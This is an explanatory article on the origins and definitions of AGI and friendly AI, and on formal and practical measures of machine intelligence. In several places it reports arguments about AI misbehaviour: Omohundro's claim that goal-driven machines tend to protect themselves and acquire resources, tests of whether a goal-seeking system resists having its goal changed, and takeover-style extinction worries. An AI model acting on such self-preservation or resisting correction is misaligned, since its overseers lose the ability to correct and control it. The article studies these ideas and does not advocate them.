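# Artificial general intelligence and friendly AI: definitions, aims and objections

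## What are artificial general intelligence and friendly AI, and where did they come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that is competent at about as wide a range of mental tasks as a human. Friendly AI is an advanced, goal-pursuing AI that reliably benefits humans and keeps doing so as it changes itself. A machine could be extremely capable and still be disastrous for people, so an AGI is not necessarily friendly. Both terms also name research programmes. A loose circle of researchers and futurists, many of whom knew one another, started these programmes within a few years of 2000.

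Writers usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, a system built for one task or one family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through sequences of legal moves and replies, examining something like 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions at the end of each sequence with a formula that chess experts had helped to tune, then played the move that led to the best score against good defence. Every part of that procedure was specific to chess. Without new programming, Deep Blue could not have played draughts or read a newspaper report of its own match, both of which Kasparov could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who named friendly AI, called Deep Blue a "glorified search tree" in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

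People disagree about whether any machine has yet achieved general intelligence. The leading candidates are language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train them to predict text, then train them further to answer questions, reason and act. A single model can write a sonnet, fix a program and explain a chess game. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark of chess problems measures skill at chess, but it is much harder to say which collection of benchmarks would measure generality.

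Yudkowsky used "Friendly" as a technical term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term describes outward behaviour and its results, and Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that it meant copying the human instinct for friendship. In one of his examples, a computer directs a city's traffic on a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left, although both want fewer deaths. A Friendly controller would choose whichever side in fact produces fewer accidents, and it would not need a pleasant voice or any fondness for drivers. A chatbot that talked its users out of their savings would be unfriendly even if they adored it.

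Most scenarios in which an AI kills a person count as unfriendly, but Yudkowsky hesitated over the machine equivalent of a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request. He also used "Friendly AI" both for a machine designed to be friendly and for one that is currently friendly. A machine can fit the first meaning but not the second if its design fails.

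### Agents and utility functions

Both programmes rely on the idea of an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky started with a thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, which keeps the room near 73. The thermostat behaves as if it had a goal, but it has no model of the room. A mind that thinks about goals represents both the world as it is and the world as it should be, predicts the result of each available action, and takes the one with the best predicted result.

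A utility function makes "best" exact. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it. Suppose a self-driving car gives 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and −100 to a crash. The motorway offers a 70% chance of arriving on time, a 25% chance of arriving late and a 5% chance of crashing. The back road is safe and always late. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding up gives the expected utility:

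- motorway: 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × (−100) = 3
- back road: 1 × 4 = 4

The car takes the back road. If the designer forgets to include crashes in the function, they count as 0 and the motorway scores 8. The car then takes the motorway, although it reasons just as well as before.

### How the general aim got its name

AI research originally aimed at general intelligence. The proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, was based on the conjecture that researchers could, at least in theory, describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*). In 1965 Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another participant, expected the problem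 of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

In the 1970s funding agencies lost patience with AI research and pressed researchers for applications. Japan's Fifth Generation project revived hopes for human-level AI in the early 1980s with a ten-year plan that included casual conversation with a computer, but those hopes had collapsed again by the end of the decade. Many researchers in the 1990s avoided the phrase "human-level" for fear of looking like dreamers. They worked instead on problems such as speech recognition, where results were easy to check and could be sold. They made real progress, and Deep Blue dates from this period.

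The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997, the year of Kasparov's defeat, for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do almost any military or industrial task that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud worried that such systems would remove a limit on arms races. People had always set the pace, and they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, whereas a military machine that ran itself would not be held back in this way. He knew the argument that machines might escape human control, but he found the prospect of advanced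 technology at war with itself more frightening.

The phrase spread only after other people reinvented it. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had moved into AI, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he knew the title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that all other systems were weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers can really have minds. Goertzel admitted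 that "general" was also a problem, since no real system will be good at everything, and that nobody had a clear idea of what "intelligence" meant outside some highly abstract mathematics.

AGI went from a name to a research field through conferences, as Goertzel described in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded. Goertzel said openly that he wanted money and collaborators for his own projects. In 2006 he held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, with Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, whom he had persuaded that AGI could solve the biology. Attendance was free, and he and Klein paid the costs, with Klein paying most. At the workshop, Goertzel found that a good many AI researchers had kept their ambitions for general AI private because talking about them could damage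 their reputations. An annual conference began in 2008.

Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method. He thought older discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one way of reaching it, and he wanted logicians, psychologists and mathematicians to take part together. He believes all this had a serious impact, but concedes that nobody can know how the field would have developed without it.

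### Friendliness as a separate problem

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. In September of that year, Yudkowsky set aside a long paper on how to code a "transhuman" AI (one beyond the human level) to write a short companion piece on making it friendly. When the institute announced a draft to a mailing list the following April, the companion piece was 740 kilobytes long and the rest of the original paper was 360. Version 1.0 followed in June 2001.

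Its opening separates the AI field's aim of understanding intelligence and creating a mind from the question of whether creating that mind will benefit the world, which Yudkowsky thought needed its own designs. The idea of a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own design, made this question urgent. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was a crude forerunner. It consisted largely of rules of thumb written as pieces of code, and some of those rules cut up, joined and altered other rules, including the rules for altering rules. Many of the products crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. Eurisko had no general intelligence, but Yudkowsky expected that a seed AI with general intelligence would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving machines.

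Such a rise would end in a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because it might work for a while but would fail later, when failure would do the most harm. He compared the right kind of caution to that of an engineer designing a toll bridge, who assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas a cautious accountant assumes half. He argued that the designer of a friendly AI should likewise plan for a jump to superintelligence in weeks or hours, with no second attempt. He also thought a very fast jump was the most likely course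 of events, so this assumption was more than a safety margin.

In its short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute contrasted its project with the robots of fiction, whose makers force them to follow a set of orders against their natural inclinations. An AI has no inclinations until somebody builds it, so the institute aimed to build one whose nature people could easily live with. It believed that true AI was possible within ten years, which it admitted was not a cautious view, and judged that making the AI friendly would take little effort compared with building it. Ten years passed without true AI, and by 2024 the institute regarded human extinction as the default result of further AI development.

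For a long time, the people who wanted to build AGI were nearly the same people who wanted to make it friendly. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with Goertzel's endorsement of it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". At the 2008 AGI conference, Steve Omohundro argued that goal-driven machines would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, an argument that became central to the case for friendly AI. Yudkowsky published on friendly AI at the 2011 conference, and Goertzel was still an adviser to MIRI in 2013.

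Goertzel also criticized how MIRI framed the problem. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, had described it as making sure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay that way. Goertzel told MIRI that this description made many assumptions and would exclude researchers who cared about the same outcome but did not think in terms of self-improving machines. He also asked whether some researchers were already working on friendly AI under other names, or wanted to but were held back by the stigma, as had happened with AGI. If there were no such people, he thought, a community would be harder to build.

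### From "friendly" to "aligned"

By then the name "friendly AI" had become a problem. Muehlhauser thought it was a poor name, though he liked "Safe AI" and "Good AI" even less, and Goertzel agreed that academics, companies and the press were unlikely to adopt it. A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) recalled that the everyday sense of "friendly" confused people. People at MIRI also complained that the word made the problem sound like one of giving a machine nice values, when MIRI also meant the engineering needed to direct a powerful machine toward any goal at all.

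The change came in the autumn of 2014. On 14 November Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, published the essay *Of myths and moonshine*. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted a passage in which he warned that the utility function a designer gives a machine may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". MIRI was drafting a research agenda at the time. A MIRI member wrote in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* that the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The finished agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, came out in December.

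It is unclear who came up with the word "alignment". The MIRI member recalled that Russell had suggested it to the institute earlier in 2014, but another contributor to the same thread asked Russell in person and reported that Russell denied coining it. A little-read conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter had already discussed "value alignment" in 2002. In the discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher David Dalrymple traced the word's later spread through a newsletter and an online forum that adopted it in 2018 to Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. He noted that OpenAI and DeepMind had also adopted it during that time.

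The meaning of "aligned" changed as the word spread. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, which is close to what "friendly" meant in 2001. Two years later MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", and other researchers use it for an AI that tries to do what its user wants. An AI can be aligned in this last sense without being friendly, for example if it helps a burglar commit burglaries.

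### The core assumptions

Neither programme has produced a finished result that everyone accepts, so it is hard to say whether either has succeeded. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on a similar difficulty in physics. In a 1970 essay, he argued that scientists do not drop a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it, and are often right not to. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core of assumptions they hold fixed and a surrounding belt of assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong.

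Newtonian astronomy shows how this works. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very near the spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. For Lakatos, a programme is progressing while its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating when the adjustments only explain away past failures.

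The core claims of the AGI programme are that general intelligence is a real capacity and more than a collection of separate skills, that a machine can have it, and that researchers should aim at it directly. Methods are outside this core and can be replaced. Goertzel was neutral about them, so any one approach could fail without discrediting the aim.

The core claims of friendly AI are that sufficiently advanced AI will act as an agent with goals, that high intelligence will not by itself make those goals good for people, and that designers must therefore settle the machine's motives before it is too powerful to correct. Assumptions about the number of such machines and how they store their goals can change without abandoning these claims. The same should be true of the speed of the intelligence explosion, although in 2001 Yudkowsky held to a fast one about as firmly as to the core claims.

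Lakatos had physics in mind, but AGI and friendly AI are both at least half engineering. For AGI, a successful prediction can be a machine that does what its designers' theory predicted and rival theories ruled out. Friendly AI is harder to judge because nobody wants to test its main prediction, that a superintelligence built without care to make it friendly would be a catastrophe. But researchers can test its smaller predictions on weaker machines, for instance by watching what a goal-seeking system does when somebody tries to change its goal.

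## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later tried to work out how to measure it precisely. He and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines each part of that statement mathematically. Their measure counts only how well an agent does. Pei Wang and François Chollet have proposed rival definitions. Wang's is based on how a system copes when it has too little time and knowledge, and Chollet's on how little a system needs in order to learn something new.

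### Universal intelligence

At each step, Legg and Hutter's agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that a machine would understand instructions. People train dogs in much the same way, and the dog has to find out what earns the treat. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

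The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
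- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects on average in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has no short program that prints it. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

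Some weighting is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong in an intelligence test.

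An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the sensible answer, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Such luck adds little to an agent's score, because Υ averages over many environments and gives more weight to simple ones.

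### A specialist against a broad learner

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The first pays the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The second is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for nothing and earn a bigger reward on the way down. Both come from Legg and Hutter's paper. The third is chess. Suppose that the shortest programs for them are 2, 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be far longer), and that two agents earn these average rewards:

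| Environment | K | Weight | Broad learner | Chess specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slide | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

- broad learner: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.328
- chess specialist: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.106

The broad learner scores three times as high, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have worked well after which observations, because even that program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

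Now suppose the programs are written in a language with a built-in command for chess. The shortest program for chess could then be 1 bit long, while alternating takes 4 bits and the slide takes 5. The weights become 0.5 for chess, 0.0625 for alternating and 0.03125 for the slide. The broad learner's score falls to about 0.131 and the specialist's rises to about 0.519, although both agents behave exactly as before.

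### AIXI, the highest scorer

In 2000, several years before he and Legg published the formula, Hutter described the agent with the highest possible Υ, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, each with the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the others. Then, for each available action, it works through every possible future, including its own best replies, and averages the total reward over all the hypotheses. It takes the action with the highest average. In the coin game, AIXI would begin with hypotheses about fair coins, biased coins and coins that follow some hidden pattern, and would gradually shift weight to one of them as it saw more tosses.

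AIXI's top score on Υ is less impressive than it sounds. Hutter had designed an earlier ranking of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived Υ from that ranking.

No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate K. The obvious way to find the shortest program that produces a given output is to run all programs, shortest first. But some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A short program still running after a year might be about to produce the right output, or it might never stop. Even with all the values of K, the calculation over every possible future would be far too large to carry out. Programs that approximate AIXI exist, but they work on a much smaller scale.

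### From a definition to a test

Υ includes K, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a person or a language model either. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition and a test are different things, and gave randomness as an example. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, a property that no finite set of checks can confirm. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of checks, somebody could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a fair defence of the definition, but every practical score is still an estimate, and people can dispute its accuracy.

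Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, using each one as an environment and weighting the agent's results by program length. To get round the problem with K, they proposed replacing it with Leonid Levin's Kt, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in his C-Test, a set of letter puzzles graded by complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with g. The test gave reasonable results for humans, but the test-taker only completes patterns and never has to act on anything.

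In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for people, animals and machines. The examiner can stop it at any time and read off a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on the same problem and acknowledged that building a practical test from Υ was "not straightforward". AI companies today compare their models on benchmarks instead.

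### The reference-machine problem

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure all program lengths in its language.

For many purposes, the choice of reference machine hardly matters. If a 300-bit program lets a second machine run everything written for the first, switching to the second adds at most 300 bits to the complexity of anything, which is negligible for a string of a trillion digits. The choice matters much more in Υ, where the complexity is in an exponent and 300 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine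 was simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative". They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to that policy. Once the agent departs from it, the agent enters what they call hell, where it receives no more reward. A computer could simulate this environment, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and on a suitably chosen reference machine it has a very short program and therefore a huge weight.

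As long as AIXI follows the policy, the threatening environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary hypotheses, so nothing AIXI sees can count against the threat. Suppose the threat starts out 100 times as probable as all the ordinary hypotheses together. An agent that departs from the policy gets nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore stick to the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. In a game that rewards correct predictions of the next binary digit, such a threat could hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, while guessing by coin toss would get about half.

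The same construction undermines the score. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Υ when measured on another. With a suitable choice of machine, any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a good way to rule out such a perverse machine, though one could object that nobody would choose it. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but this approach did not yield an answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with few extra bits, and whose own programs the standard machine can run with similarly few. Somebody would then have to choose the standard, and the rule would still admit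 some perverse machines. With the numbers above, the perverse machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

Another response is to make the agent explore, since AIXI gets stuck because it never tries the forbidden action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Eventually it will act on a hypothesis that doesn't include the threat. But some environments contain real traps, and an agent that explores enough to learn about everything will fall into some of them. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure Υ, which depends on the reference machine whatever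 the agent does.

The 2015 worst-case result proves that some machines give absurd rankings. It leaves open whether all reasonably simple machines would rank a human as more intelligent than a thermostat. They probably would, but this is a hunch about which machines are reasonable, and a mathematical definition was supposed to remove the need for hunches.

### Wang: coping with too little

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks that AIXI is not intelligent at all. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system must be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open, with no restriction on what it may be told or asked to do. A receptionist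 at a busy hotel works under all of these conditions, as do most people most of the time.

Adaptation here means using past experience to deal with new situations. Wang counts a sensible adjustment as intelligent if it fits what the system has seen, even though it may make things worse if the world suddenly changes. On this view, the player who says yes to the thirteenth note behaves intelligently even though the answer gets the player shot. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any receptionist, but it has no intelligence because it learns nothing. In a world that never changed, fixed abilities would usually be simpler and more efficient.

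AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computing power. It considers every possibility and picks the best, so it never has to decide what to ignore. Wang argues that people do not normally consider exhaustive search an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied.

Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions like Wang's and called the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if resources are always limited, a definition does not need to say so, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

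The rat is a good objection to dividing performance by brain size, but not to Wang's definition. He requires a system to work under scarcity and gives no extra credit for a small brain. The super-powerful computer is a more serious problem for him. He has to say that a machine that could solve every problem by brute force would have no intelligence, which most people would find odd. Such a machine would be just as useful, or as dangerous, as an intelligent one.

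Wang also objects that in AIXI's world the agent can change the rewards it gets but not the environment. This seems too strong. In Legg and Hutter's framework, each observation can depend on everything the agent has done so far, so an agent can burn down a house and then observe the ashes. It cannot change the laws by which fire produces ash.

Wang's definition has no formula, and he does not think a complete one is possible, since intelligence is partly an empirical matter. He judges a definition by whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. His own gives designers plenty of guidance but no way to compare two systems that both adapt. In their reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin argued that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition, as it does when people talk about clever animals or human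 experts. Wang comes closer to this view in a chapter of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where he defines intelligence as an ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

The choice of definition affects what "superintelligence" can mean. AIXI has the highest possible score on Υ, and humans may fall far below it. Wang defines intelligence as a set of principles that a system can follow fully, partly or not at all. A machine that followed them with better hardware could outperform people at many problems, but he thinks it would remain comprehensible because its designers would already understand the principles. That understanding would not make the machine safe, since people can understand the principles of chess and still be unable to predict a chess program's next move.

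### Chollet: learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, criticized how his field measured progress. He argued that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing the necessary knowledge into the system or by giving it unlimited practice. A high score is then weak evidence of whether the system could learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

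*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives the measure in words: the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. Chollet also takes account of generalisation difficulty, or how far the tasks differ from what the system has already met. For a fixed level of skill, a simplified version is:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

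Chollet's full measure averages over a range of tasks. Suppose two learners both solve 80 out of 100 new puzzles. The first began with 2 units of relevant built-in knowledge and got 8 units from practice. The second began with 100 units, because its engineers wrote in many hints, and got 400 from practice. If the new puzzles were equally unfamiliar to both, with a difficulty of 1, the first learner would score 1/(2 + 8), or 1/10, and the second 1/(100 + 400), or 1/500, a fiftyfold difference. But the second learner has practised so much that most of the new puzzles resemble old ones. If that cuts the difficulty for that learner to 0.2, its score is 0.2/500, and the first learner is 250 times as efficient.

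Υ would separate them much less. It penalises slow learning, since an agent that is still practising collects less reward, but it does not penalise knowledge the agent started with. Legg and Hutter openly accepted this, saying they would not care if an agent with a high score turned out to be a gigantic table of precomputed answers. For Chollet, such a table is all prior knowledge and has almost no intelligence, however many questions it gets right.

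Humans have built-in knowledge too, so a fair comparison with machines has to allow for it. Chollet drew on a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. He proposed that a test should assume exactly this knowledge and avoid anything learned, even the meaning of an arrow. His ARC puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, follow this plan.

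Chollet also rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible agent on one scale. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet argued that this is because the first problem resembles navigation, which human brains evolved to handle. He concluded that human intelligence is general only over a certain range of tasks, and that measuring machines against this range is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

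Chollet's measure uses the same theory of program length as Υ, so it also needs a reference language and nobody can calculate it exactly. Its denominator is hard even to estimate, because only the part of a language model's enormous training text that helps with a given puzzle should count, and nobody knows how to work out how much that is. In practice, researchers use puzzles designed to make most prior knowledge useless. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this may tie the definition so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures a talent for those puzzles. This is a problem with the test more than with the idea, since researchers could measure learning efficiency on other skills, such as plumbing or Portuguese.

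### Who chooses the weights?

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the cultural bias of ordinary intelligence tests by using all computable environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects their use of Occam's razor to favour simple environments. Their argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe and does not show that success in a simple world is worth more than success in a complicated one. A hospital deciding whether a machine can run its wards needs to know how well it performs on wards, even if describing a ward takes a long program.

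Majumdar (2026) generalizes this point in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that a system can only be general relative to a stated range of tasks, a weighting of those tasks and a budget of resources. No machine can succeed at every task, so an achievable definition must narrow the range, and what counts as general then depends mostly on which tasks remain. He also proves that a tiny change in the weighting can make a system lose its status as an AGI. This is a problem for definitions with a pass mark, which a system may only just meet. It is less of a problem for a sliding scale like Υ, where a small change in the weights can only change the score by a small amount. The problem for Υ is that switching reference machines can change the weights enormously.

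Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject both formal measures as definitions of AGI. They call Legg and Hutter's "not feasible", because no finite machine could do well in all computable environments, and Chollet's "not consistent", because he uses the word "general" for an ability that he admits is limited. The first objection holds against anyone who tries to build a machine with a near-perfect Υ, but Υ can still rank imperfect machines. The second is mostly about the word "general". Chollet says which range of tasks he means and why he chose it, and he accepts that the value of one range over another is "entirely subjective".

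## How is AGI measured in practice, and has it been built?

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's ratio are too hard to apply when deciding whether a particular machine is an AGI, so most companies and researchers compare the machine with people instead. They disagree about which people, which tasks and how well the machine has to do, so the same model can be an AGI under one definition but not another. By December 2026 the best public models met the loosest definitions but not the one in OpenAI's charter. It was unclear whether they met several others, because the tests were incomplete or the scores were out of date.

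### Defining AGI by work and profit

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its April 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would need little supervision and would have to do better than people at more than half of the work that somebody pays for. OpenAI did not say whether to measure that work by jobs, hours or wages, or make clear whether it includes physical work. Plumbing is economically valuable, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. In *Position*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the closure as a sign that the company did not mean to include such jobs.

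Morris and colleagues liked the charter's focus on what a machine can do rather than how it works. They objected that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a capable machine might produce no economic value if laws or customs kept it out of the workplace. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that economic value also depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A nurse's work would have more economic value in a country that paid nurses better, even if the nurse did the same things.

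For several years a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI" technologies. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle when that had happened. According to documents described by the news site The Information in 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

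The companies dropped these terms on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI's (2026) summary of the new agreement, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

The profit test was a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, pointed out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. A real AGI could also fail the test if competition from equally good rivals kept its profits low.

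### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues proposed their own scheme, Levels of AGI, partly inspired by the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. It rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system must handle most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above Level 0, which means no AI, the thresholds as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them are:

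| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | On a par with an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | As good as the median skilled adult, or better |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

From Level 2 up, models are compared only with people who have the skill in question. A model's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1. Those models could write short essays and simple code at Level 2, but they were unreliable on mathematics and facts. Morris and colleagues thought that Level 2, Competent AGI, matched most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter described something closer to Level 4. They also acknowledged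 that nobody could apply the levels strictly without a standard set of tasks.

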